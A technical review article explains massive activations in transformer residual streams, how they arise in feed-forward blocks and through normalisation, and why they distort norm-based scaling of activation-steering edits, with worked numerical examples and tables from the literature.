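# Massive activations in transformer residual streams and how they distort norm-based scaling of activation edits

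## The residual stream, its norm and edits made to it

Most current large language models are transformers, which turn each token of their input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revise it layer by layer until they can predict the next token. Researchers can change what a model does by editing these vectors while it runs, for instance by adding another vector that makes refusals rarer. They often set the length of the added vector to some fraction of the length of the vector it joins. In many models, that length comes mostly from a few enormous coordinates, known as massive activations, so an addition that is a small fraction of the total length can still be large compared with the remaining coordinates.

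### A table of tokens by dimensions

The residual stream is the running total that passes through a transformer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) preferred this term to the older "embedding" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. You can picture it as a table with one row per token and one column per dimension, so a text of n tokens in a model of width d fills n × d cells. The width ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model common in this literature, has 1,600 dimensions, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. Each column represents the same dimension at every token and layer.

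At the start the table holds the token embeddings, one learned vector for each entry in the vocabulary. Every layer then makes two additions, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full. An attention block gathers information from the current token and earlier ones and adds the result to the current token's row. A feed-forward block then processes each row separately and adds its own result. With h for one row and F for either block, the update is

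h ← h + F(h)

At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus the output of every block so far. Whatever one block adds stays there unless a later block adds its negative.

In modern models, F takes as input a copy of h rescaled to a standard size, but its output is added to the unnormalised stream. (Early transformers normalised after each block instead.) The stream can therefore grow to any size, but the input to each block doesn't reflect that size.

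### The norm, RMSNorm and LayerNorm

The norm of a row is its Euclidean length:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

The norm ‖h‖ depends on the width d. If every coordinate had magnitude 1, the norm would be 40 in GPT-2 XL and 64 in Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing the norm by √d gives the root-mean-square size, RMS(h) = ‖h‖/√d, which is the size of a typical coordinate if the coordinates all have similar magnitudes. Because the norm squares each coordinate, one that is 30 times larger than its neighbours contributes as much to ‖h‖² as 900 of them.

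RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced and which Llama 2 adopted, divides a row by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain γ:

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h)

Normalization divides the whole row by a single number, then multiplies each dimension by its own gain, which is fixed after training. A dimension that is huge in the raw stream can still be small in a block's input if its gain is small.

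LayerNorm, the older procedure, first subtracts the mean μ of the row's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and adds a learned shift β after the gain:

LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ · (hᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ

In practice, implementations add a tiny constant under the root to prevent division by zero; *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as an example. Zhang and Sennrich dropped the mean because they suspected that the benefit came from the rescaling, and they got comparable performance with 7% to 64% less running time. When the mean is zero, σ equals RMS(h), so LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide by the same number. The weights of a LayerNorm model can also be rewritten so that its stream always has mean zero, without changing its outputs, so what follows uses RMSNorm with little loss of generality.

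Apart from the effect of that tiny constant, RMSNorm(s·h) = RMSNorm(h) for any positive number s, so the next block gets the same input even if a token's row h becomes ten times longer.

### Adding a steering vector

An activation edit replaces h with

h′ = h + a·v

where v is a direction of length 1 and a is the length of the edit. When the purpose is to change the model's behaviour, v (or the unscaled vector it comes from) is a steering vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built theirs from a single pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the stream while the model processed some unrelated prompt. A vector for weddings, added to GPT-2 XL at the best layer, got the model onto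 the topic more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without it.

Later work mostly averages over many examples. The difference-in-means method takes the mean activation over prompts where the target behaviour is present and subtracts the mean over prompts where it is absent. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) call it the most established method. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took 300 multiple-choice questions per behaviour and ran each one twice, once with the answer letter that matched the behaviour (sycophancy, say) and once with the letter that did not. They then averaged the differences in the stream at the letter's position. The raw difference has an arbitrary length. Dividing by that length gives v, so that the strength alone controls the size of the intervention, as *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026)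 puts it.

Researchers also differ in which rows they edit. Turner and colleagues added their vector at a subset of positions. Others add theirs at every token, or only from the start of the model's answer onward. The choice matters because rows in the same table can have very different norms.

### Why a raw coefficient does not carry over

Papers often report steering strength only as a coefficient, which means little outside the setting where it was used. Turner and colleagues, for example, say theirs is typically below 15.

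Part of the trouble is that an edit's length depends on the length of the unscaled vector as well as the coefficient. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the steering vectors for Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 have an average norm of 4,664, and most of the experiments use a coefficient of 4, so the edits are about 18,700 long on average. With a unit-length vector, the same coefficient gives an edit of length 4. Scaling every vector to unit length removes this discrepancy.

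It does not remove the other one, which is the size of the stream that receives the edit. The next block gets a normalised copy of h + a·v, and normalisation discards overall length, so one can divide through by ‖h‖ without changing anything:

RMSNorm(h + a·v) = RMSNorm( h/‖h‖ + (a/‖h‖)·v )

On the right-hand side, a appears only in the ratio a/‖h‖. Doubling the norm of the stream therefore halves the edit's relative size, just as halving a would. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, make the same observation about the updates from a model's own layers, which are added to the stream as an edit is. An update that turns a short residual vector substantially will barely turn a long one.

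And the norm does vary, first of all with depth. Expanding the square of one addition shows why:

‖h + F‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·F + ‖F‖²

The last term is never negative, so the row gets longer unless F points against h strongly enough for the middle term to cancel it. Even an output at right angles to h adds length. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers the simplest case, in which the layers add independent random vectors of length 1. The middle terms then average to zero, the squared norm after L layers averages L, and the norm grows like √L. In a real model, each block computes its output from the stream, so the outputs are not independent of it. Early in training they point roughly along it, and Figliolia and Millidge argue that the norm can then grow almost in proportion to the number of layers.

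The residual stream norm in GPT-2 XL grows faster than √L. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through the model and found that the norm rises by a factor of about 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41. This compounds to roughly 4.9 over those 36 layers, whereas independent additions of equal size would give about √(41/5), or 2.9. They also calculated how much the norm would grow if the blocks' actual outputs were uncorrelated with the stream, and the result fell well short of the measured growth.

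Much of the growth seems to come from the weights. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random inputs of standard size to the feed-forward blocks, the outputs at layers 30 to 43 still grew at the observed rate. They favour the explanation that a block cannot easily cancel what is already in the stream, because it receives only a normalised copy that lacks the true scale, but can easily outweigh it by making new additions 4.5% larger. This is plausible but not established, and they say they have not fully worked out the mechanics.

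The residual stream's norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers in most of the models compared, but in some models from the research group EleutherAI it fell over part of the depth. The beginning-of-text token followed a different, irregular curve, so no single norm profile fits every token even within one model.

Design choices widen the spread in norms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a connection that divides the stream by the square root of the number of blocks so far, which keeps its root-mean-square size roughly constant if the blocks' outputs are independent and equally large. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead treats growth as a useful signal of depth, and its 1.3-billion-parameter models carry between 4 and 100 times the variance of the designs they started from, or 2 to 10 times the norm.

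Suppose someone tunes an edit at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL and settles on a = 10. To keep the same proportion at layer 41, they would need a to be about 49, and they couldn't work out the right value for another model from the 10 alone. The usual remedy is brute-force search. Hundia and colleagues tried five multipliers at each of 22 layers, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour in each model. They point out that the search has to be repeated for every new setting because the best layer often differs across behaviours and models.

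### Relative strength

The obvious repair is to state the strength as a ratio,

c = a / R

where R is some reference norm taken from the stream at the layer of the edit. This relative strength has no units. With c = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as the reference. The edited row does not become 30% longer, a distinction that *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) takes care to draw: if v is at right angles to h and R is h's own norm, the row grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.3²), about 4.4%.

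The ratio is exact only for the next block's input, because each block then adds its own output to the stream. An edit made with c = 0.3 at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL would be about 6% of the stream's norm by layer 41 if no block added to or removed any of it, though by then the edit would have affected every block in between.

Some evidence suggests that relative strength is the more informative number. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, and expressed each edit as a fraction of the average norm at its layer. Across 56 tuned edits, models tended to get worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text as the fraction increased, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The linear correlation is 0.63 for the four models pooled and between 0.71 and 0.94 within each model, which is what we would expect if the same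 fraction did more damage in some models than in others. Some models could be more robust than others, or the average norm could be a poor basis for comparing edits across models.

Raj's R is a mean over tokens, while *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering* uses a median and leaves out the first token of the text. Both are reasonable interpretations of "the norm of the residual stream", and they give nearly the same value when all rows and coordinates are of similar size.

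The coordinates of a row need not be similar in size. In a model with only four dimensions, the row h = (1, 1, 1, 30) has a squared norm of 1 + 1 + 1 + 900 = 903, so its norm is about 30.05, and the last coordinate supplies 99.7% of the squared total. Suppose an edit with c = 0.1, using the row's own norm as R, raises the first coordinate and lowers the second by equal amounts. The edit is about 3.0 long and turns the row into (3.12, −1.12, 1, 30), which roughly triples the first coordinate and changes the sign of the second. The same edit to the row (1, 1, 1, 1), whose norm is 2, gives (1.14, 0.86, 1, 1), changing the first two coordinates by only 14%. Both edits have a relative strength of 0.1 and the rows differ only in their last coordinate, yet the first edit is 15 times as long as the second.

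Whether the first edit is a "10%" edit depends on how much the next block uses the fourth coordinate. If the block uses it as much as its size suggests, then most of the block's input is unchanged and 10% is a fair description. If the gain on that dimension is close to zero, the block uses almost entirely the other three coordinates, whose joint length was only 1.73 before the edit added a vector of length 3.0 to them. Leaving the fourth coordinate out of R would have made the edit 17 times shorter. The ratio c is therefore a meaningful measure of an edit's size only after one has decided which norm should be the reference.

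## What counts as a massive activation

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon and defined it numerically in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They fed short sentences to Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and plotted the residual stream at a middle layer. Each plot contained about 40,000 coordinates, and at most four of them stood out. The largest had a magnitude of roughly 2,000, about 10,000 times the median of 0.2.

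Sun and colleagues define a massive activation as a coordinate, meaning one dimension at one token, whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude across all tokens and dimensions at that layer. They call this definition loose.

### The first measurements

Sun and colleagues reported these magnitudes and locations for three models:

| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Tenth largest | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
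|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477.3; 156.9 | 45.7 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | The first token; the first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 50.5; 47.1 | 43.5 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | The first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,014.5; 467.8; 302.8 | 182.8 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | The first token, delimiters, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

LLaMA2-13B is the clearest case, with two coordinates above 780 and nothing else above 51. LLaMA2-7B is less clear. Sun and colleagues count only four massive activations in it, but its fifth-largest value, 156.9, is also above 100 and is about 785 times the median, which could count as "about 1,000". In Mixtral, even the tenth-largest value is above 180, and the magnitudes decrease without an obvious gap.

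The four values in LLaMA2-7B seem to form two pairs. The first is 1.69 times the second, and the third is 1.68 times the fourth, as we would expect if the same two dimensions were large at two tokens, with different sizes but the same ratio. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a regular feature of massive activations, in which the affected dimensions become large together and keep almost fixed ratios.

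The values of massive activations barely depend on the text. Across 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, the largest coordinate in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the average. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the average. For coordinates of ordinary size, it was larger than the average. Sun and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as fixed biases. Although these activations are nearly constant, setting four of them to zero is enough to ruin LLaMA2-7B's output.

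### Which tokens carry them

Each model has massive activations in fixed dimensions, but the kinds of tokens that have them differ between models. LLaMA2-13B, GPT-2 and MPT had them only at the first token. LLaMA2-7B also had them at the first full stop or newline, so a text with neither contained two massive activations rather than four. Models including LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2 had them at the first token, at delimiters and at certain words that carry little meaning. In long inputs to Mixtral, the tokens with massive activations mostly came early.

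"The first token" can mean the first token of the text itself or the special beginning-of-text marker that many tokenizers put before it. Including the marker can change which token has the massive activations. Sun and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments. When they included it, the locations stayed the same in the two smaller LLaMA2 models, but some of Mixtral's massive activations moved to the marker. *House of Cards* (2024) reports massive activations at the first position in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Phi-3, and at the marker in Mistral, Mixtral, two Gemma-2 models and also Llama-3. When the marker came first, every family had massive activations there.

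Whether a measurement finds massive activations also depends on which tokens are sampled, so a low maximum over selected words is weak evidence that a model has none. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded the residual stream at chosen words in ordinary sentences. They found maximum magnitudes of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Sun and colleagues, however, had found massive activations in Llama-3-8B. The likeliest explanation is that the chosen words were almost never the tokens that carry them.

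Massive activations in the chat-tuned versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral had largely the same values and positions as in the originals, although those at newlines disappeared in the chat-tuned Mixtral.

### Where they begin and end

Massive activations appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B they were absent after the first layer and present after the second, then stayed nearly the same size until layer 30 of 32. They appeared at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and at layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B. Such a jump would not come from gradual accumulation, which explains why the overall norm grows with depth in GPT-2 XL.

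*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* locates the jump more precisely by examining attention and feed-forward blocks separately, and it also covers newer models. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds the extreme values, and that of layer 31 adds values of the opposite sign, which cancel them. In Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the jump occurs at the feed-forward block of layer 7, and the last two layers undo it. In some models, the jump takes more than one step. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, builds its massive activations in the feed-forward blocks of layers 4 and 5.

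Between the jump and the cancellation, other blocks typically change those dimensions by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values already there. Anyone who edits the residual stream of such a model at any middle layer will therefore find the same few enormous coordinates at almost the same size.

### Cells, columns and rows

Researchers use several similar terms for large values in the residual stream. In a table with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, a massive activation is a single extreme cell. Outlier features and residual sinks are columns with large values in many rows. A token with a long vector is a row with a large norm, whatever the cause. One model can have all of these at once, and a single dimension can contribute to more than one.

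The outlier feature is the oldest of these ideas. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to run large models with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones. An 8-bit number has only about 255 levels to cover the full range of values, so a few large values leave too little precision for the rest. The team found that the large values kept appearing in the same dimensions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlying values across all layers, all in six dimensions.

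Dettmers and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it met three conditions:

- its magnitude reached at least 6.0;
- it did so in at least 25% of layers;
- it did so at 6% or more of the token positions.

These thresholds are practical choices. The magnitude cut-off is 6.0 because predictions stopped getting worse once every dimension with a value of 6.0 or more was computed in 16-bit arithmetic. The other two cut-offs were chosen because they left exactly one outlier feature in the smallest model, which had 125 million parameters.

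When Sun and colleagues applied these thresholds to LLaMA2, requiring a dimension to pass on more than 90 of 100 sequences, they found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which were dimensions with massive activations. This makes sense because the 6% threshold is 246 tokens in a 4,096-token sequence, and dimensions 1415 and 2533 hold massive activations at only two tokens. They could still have qualified by exceeding 6.0 at many other tokens, but evidently did not.

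In short texts the same test could fail to separate the two. One token in a ten-token sentence is 10% of the positions, so a massive activation at the first token would satisfy the 6% condition. A value of 6.0 also means different things in the two groups' work, because Dettmers and colleagues looked at the inputs to the model's weight matrices, many of which are normalised copies of the stream, whereas Sun and colleagues mostly worked with the raw stream.

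"Residual sink" is a newer name for much the same kind of column. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a few fixed dimensions with persistently large activations across most tokens, and cites the outlier features of Dettmers and colleagues as earlier observations of them. The name reflects their resemblance to attention sinks, the tokens that draw much of the attention from all the others. The paper's training experiments suggest that the large values help the model control the scale of the other dimensions when it normalises the stream.

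Qiu and colleagues define residual sinks without a numerical threshold. They rank dimensions by average magnitude over all tokens, layers and inputs, then look for those that stand out. The average alone could mislead, because a single massive activation can raise it. Suppose a dimension has magnitude 2,622 at the first of 4,096 tokens and about 0.24, the ordinary level, at the others. Its average is 0.88, more than three times the ordinary level. Its median over tokens would stay near 0.24, whereas a true residual sink would have a high median.

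A row with a large norm need not contain a massive activation. If all 4,096 coordinates of a row had magnitude 47.6, its norm would be about 3,050, roughly the same as that of LLaMA2-7B's first token, yet no coordinate would reach 100. A sink token also need not have an extreme row, since "sink" here refers to the attention the token receives. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which replacing the plain running sum over layers with a weighted selection cut the mean largest value in the stream from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention going to sinks rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202. These were small pilot models, and both means are below 100, although the paper discusses the values as massive activations.

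### Four models with different combinations

Qiu and colleagues compared four open-weight models on the same inputs. They found that the categories can overlap, and that columns can remain when the extreme cells are gone.

| Model | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Present | Dimensions 1806 and 1423, above 1,000 at the first token | Dimension 1423 |
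| DeepSeek-V3 | Present | Present | Present |
| Qwen3-Next | Weaker | None prominent; the largest value is 38.5 | Dimension 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | None at real tokens | None | Present |

Dimension 1423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B holds a massive activation at the first token and is still consistently large at most other tokens, which makes it the clearest counterexample to any strict separation. Sun and colleagues' finding of no overlap in LLaMA2 therefore does not carry over to every transformer. Removing only the first token from a norm calculation in this Qwen model would leave a large dimension in nearly all the remaining rows.

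Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS differ from the other two models in their attention blocks. Qwen3-Next has learned gates that can scale down the output of attention, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned sinks that take up attention without occupying a token. Both changes give the model another way to do what attention sinks do. Neither model has massive activations, but both still have residual sinks, so the norm used for scaling may not reflect the ordinary dimensions even when massive activations are absent.

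Four models are a small sample, and the comparison plots average the stream over all layers, which hides differences between layers. The labels also do not fully match the 2024 criterion. Qiu and colleagues say that linear attention eliminates massive activations in one of the models they trained, although the largest value there is 510. A reader needs the largest value, the median and the number of affected tokens to interpret a claim of "no massive activations".

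### Spikes and plateaus in hybrid models

Qwen3-Next is one of a growing number of hybrid models, which use full attention in only some layers. The other layers use linear attention or a similar mechanism, which carries forward a fixed-size summary instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that in these models the familiar rise, plateau and fall of massive activations can break up into a series of peaks.

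They followed the token that received the most attention and recorded its largest coordinate at each layer. Taking the maximum over all tokens would have mixed up different tokens, because in hybrids the token with the largest coordinate changes more often from layer to layer. In models with one full-attention layer in every 12, the largest coordinate peaked immediately before the full-attention layer in 99.4% to 100% of cases, across five types of linear attention and two model sizes.

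The values fall less between peaks when full-attention layers are more frequent. Su and colleagues divided the magnitude in the layers between two peaks by the smaller peak, capping the ratio at 100%. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model using a kind of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet, the average was 18% with one full-attention layer in 12, 27% with one in six and 78% with one in three. When full-attention layers are this frequent, the separate peaks merge into something close to the plateau of an ordinary transformer.

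The same layout appeared in 12 public models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters. The layers where massive activations occurred were more predictable than their magnitudes, which in Qwen3.5, for example, did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Qwen3.5 also has gates on its full-attention layers, and in the experiments such gates greatly shrank the peaks but did not remove them. This fits the low maximum in Qwen3-Next, which could have a weak version of the pattern without any value near 100.

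Choosing the layer for a scaled edit takes more care in a hybrid with sparse full attention. Moving the edit by two layers in the middle of such a model could change the size of the extreme coordinates by a factor of five, while the same move in LLaMA2-7B hardly changes them.

### The outlier share

To find out what these values do to a norm, we need to know how much of it they supply. The outlier share of a row h is

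ρ = (sum of hᵢ² over the outlier dimensions) / ‖h‖²

The outlier share ρ is the fraction of the squared norm of an activation vector h that lies in the outlier dimensions. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the token, the layer and which dimensions are chosen as outliers. If all coordinates had the same size, two dimensions out of 4,096 would have a share of 0.05%. The norm over the remaining dimensions is ‖h‖√(1 − ρ), which is half the full norm at ρ = 0.75 and a tenth of it at ρ = 0.99.

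Take LLaMA2-7B's first token, and assume that the top two values in the table, 2,622 and 1,547, belong to it. Their squares add up to

2,622² + 1,547² ≈ 9,268,000

The other 4,094 coordinates require an assumption, because the published figure is only a median. Suppose they are roughly Gaussian with mean zero, and that the median magnitude of 0.2 for the whole table also holds for this row. Half the values of a Gaussian lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero, so the standard deviation is 0.2/0.6745, or about 0.297. The sum of squares is then about

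4,094 × 0.297² ≈ 360

That makes ρ = 9,268,000/9,268,360, or about 99.996%. The norm is about 3,044 for the whole row and about 19 for the ordinary dimensions alone.

The real coordinates have heavier tails than a Gaussian. A Gaussian with this median would put the top 1% of magnitudes above 0.76, whereas Sun and colleagues measured 1.1, and a few values are far larger. If the fifth value in the table, 156.9, were also on the first token and counted as an ordinary coordinate, ρ would fall to 99.7%. If the next six values were too, each as large as the table allows, ρ would be about 98.7%. The exact value of ρ depends on the assumption, but two dimensions dominate this norm in all of these cases.

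The same reasoning shows how large a single coordinate must be to dominate a row. If it is k times the median magnitude and the others are Gaussian, then

ρ ≈ k² / (k² + 2.2·(d − 1))

where 2.2 is 1/0.6745², the ratio between the variance and the squared median. In a row of 4,096 dimensions, a coordinate at 1,000 times the median has a share of 99%. But one at only 95 times the median already has half. With a median of 0.2, that is a value of 19, far below the threshold of 100. The largest value in Qwen3-Next, 38.5, could thus be decisive or almost negligible, depending on the rest of its row. In a row of 4,096 dimensions it would supply 80% of the squared norm if the median were 0.2, and 4% if the median were 2.

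## How massive activations arise and what they do

In most models that researchers have traced, a feed-forward block near the start of the network writes the massive activations almost at once, and residual addition carries them through later layers. Much of their effect comes through normalisation.

### The layer that writes the values

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, call the layer where massive activations first appear the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B, their main example, it is layer 7. Before layer 7, the first token's row is about the same size as the others. Two steps within the layer then make it much larger.

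The process starts with the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block. If all gains were 1, RMSNorm would give every row the same norm, √d. With unequal gains, a row has a larger norm after RMSNorm when its large coordinates lie in high-gain dimensions, and at layer 7 the first token's row is far more concentrated in those dimensions than other rows are. The feed-forward block then greatly amplifies the difference. Shi and colleagues conclude that this block is the main cause of massive activations, while RMSNorm regulates how large the values get.

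Qwen3-4B has no beginning-of-text marker, so its first token can be any word. Even so, after layer 7 the first-token rows of different texts have similar norms and point in nearly the same direction.

Qwen2.5 7B is an exception to the single-layer account because its massive activations build up over two layers. GPT-2 Medium may not fit the account at all. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, attribute the largest jump in its first token's norm, from about 500 to 3,600, to attention in layer 3.

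### The input that triggers it

A feed-forward block processes each token separately, so the immediate cause of a massive activation must lie in that token's input vector. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that one large coordinate in that vector is enough to cause one.

Their explanation applies to gated feed-forward blocks, the usual kind in current models. With z for the normalised row, such a block computes

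y = W_down( SiLU(W_gate z) ⊙ W_up z )

The matrices W_gate and W_up each turn z into a longer list of numbers (from 2,048 to 8,192 in Llama 3.2 1B). The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Each product scales one column of W_down, and the block adds the sum of these scaled columns to the stream. SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e^(−t)) is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to zero when t is large and negative.

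Suppose that coordinate i of z has a value x far larger than the rest. Entry j of W_gate z is then roughly x·Gⱼᵢ, and entry j of W_up z is roughly x·Uⱼᵢ, where G and U stand for the entries of the two matrices. If x·Gⱼᵢ is positive, SiLU passes it on almost unchanged and the product is x²·Gⱼᵢ·Uⱼᵢ. If it is negative, the product is close to zero. So for large x

y ≈ x² · Σⱼ Gⱼᵢ Uⱼᵢ wⱼ

where wⱼ is column j of W_down and the sum includes only those j for which x·Gⱼᵢ is positive. Doubling x quadruples the output without changing its direction. If the few columns with the largest coefficients have most of their length in the same one or two dimensions, the output does too, and those are the massive activations.

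Dimension 894, which Mao and colleagues call the gating channel, is the coordinate that matters in Llama 3.2 1B. For one string of five random tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other four. No other coordinate of the first token's input reached 2. Column 1417 alone accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients, and the theoretical output points almost exactly along that column. The resulting massive activations reach about 400.

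They also fed the block random vectors. Massive activations appeared in the output when they swapped the largest value into dimension 894, but not when they swapped it into dimension 0 or 1742.

Each of the other five models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, had its own gating channel at a feed-forward block between the second and the fifth. In three of them, the trigger is a large negative value. The gating channel can differ from the dimensions where the massive activations end up. In LLaMA2-7B, the gating channel is dimension 310, while the massive activations are in dimensions 1415 and 2533.

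*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* had already described these blocks as quadratic amplifiers that respond to a particular input direction. Its derivation assumes that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged for the affected tokens. Mao and colleagues checked this by comparing SiLU's input and output at the first token. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they judge that only LLaMA2-7B, of their six models, approximately meets the assumption. Their own derivation doesn't need the assumption, but it is exact only as x grows without limit.

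A large value in the gating channel is sufficient for massive activations, but it does not seem to be necessary. Mao and colleagues overwrote the channel at the first token of ten ordinary sentences in Llama 3.2 1B and measured the share of attention that this token received in the next block. The share was 0.89 with the natural value of about 8.8, and it stayed there when they set the channel to zero, or even to −2.5. It dropped to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below, where the massive activations were gone. The formula suggests a reason. A strongly negative value closes the gate on column 1417, whereas a value of zero leaves the decision to the rest of the row, which apparently keeps the gate open. (The 0.46 is also less of a sink than it sounds. The first token can attend only to itself, so even uniform attention would give it a share of 0.29 in a ten-token sentence.)

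### How they form during training

This does not explain why a model develops such a block. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tracked massive activations through training, using small models of their own and saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public models from EleutherAI.

The dimensions where massive activations arise seem arbitrary. With the same architecture and data, a 51-million-parameter model had its largest value in dimension 207 under one random seed and in dimension 263 under another. Three runs of Pythia-410m had no dimension in common among their top three. The dimensions also settle early in training. In the main Pythia-410m run, the final top three were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so.

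The outlier share kept changing for much longer. Between step 16,000 and the end of training, the fraction of the sink token's squared norm in those three dimensions rose from 0.55 to 0.99. The same three dimensions were the outliers at both checkpoints, but the norm of the remaining dimensions fell from 67% to 10% of the full norm. A reference norm that works for a partly trained model may be very inaccurate for the finished one.

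Training may favour large values because they reduce gradients, the derivatives used to adjust the weights. RMSNorm divides by RMS(h), so a small change to a row with a large norm alters the output less than the same change to a row with a small norm. The gradient that reaches the row therefore scales as 1/RMS(h). A token that all later tokens attend to receives gradients from all of them, and a large norm reduces the total.

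McClendon and colleagues tested the proportionality by zeroing large dimensions one at a time in their 51-million-parameter model. The gradient's norm multiplied by RMS(h) stayed nearly constant, as the explanation predicts. But removing the largest value changed RMS(h) by only about 5%, so in this model many dimensions across the row contribute to the damping.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, limits the growth of massive activations. When McClendon and colleagues resumed training near the peak, the median magnitude kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The peak size of the largest value scaled roughly as 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so four times as much decay would about halve it. The size of massive activations therefore depends partly on a setting that developers choose for other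 reasons. These experiments used a very small model in which the largest coordinates are not clearly separated from the rest, and the numbers may differ in models where a few coordinates are far larger than the others.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues showed in 2024 that massive activations affect a model's performance. They overwrote the activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They measured perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better) and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

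| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B reduced its average accuracy on five tests to slightly below the level of random guessing, which is about 40% because three of the tests offer two answers per question and the other two mostly offer four. Zeroing four activations of median size had no effect.

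Setting the values to their averages over 100 other texts changed almost nothing. The model therefore needs these coordinates to be large but doesn't use how they vary between texts. Sun and colleagues therefore call massive activations biases, after the constants that many neural network layers add to their output regardless of input. Unlike those constants, which developers include by design, massive activations emerge during training, and the model stores them in the rows of tokens that carry little information. The first token suits this purpose because every training text has one and every later token can attend to it.

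The experiment is evidence against deleting outlier dimensions from the residual stream. It does not apply to leaving them out when calculating a reference norm, because that does not change the stream.

### From massive activations to attention sinks

When a few coordinates are very large, normalisation shrinks the others so much that the attention block receives a nearly constant input, with almost nothing left to distinguish one first token from another. In the earlier estimate for the first token of LLaMA2-7B, the norm of about 3,044 gives a root-mean-square size of 47.6. Before applying its gains, RMSNorm turns the two large values into 55 and 33, and an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 into 0.004. At an ordinary token, the same 0.2 would become about 0.67, 160 times as much.

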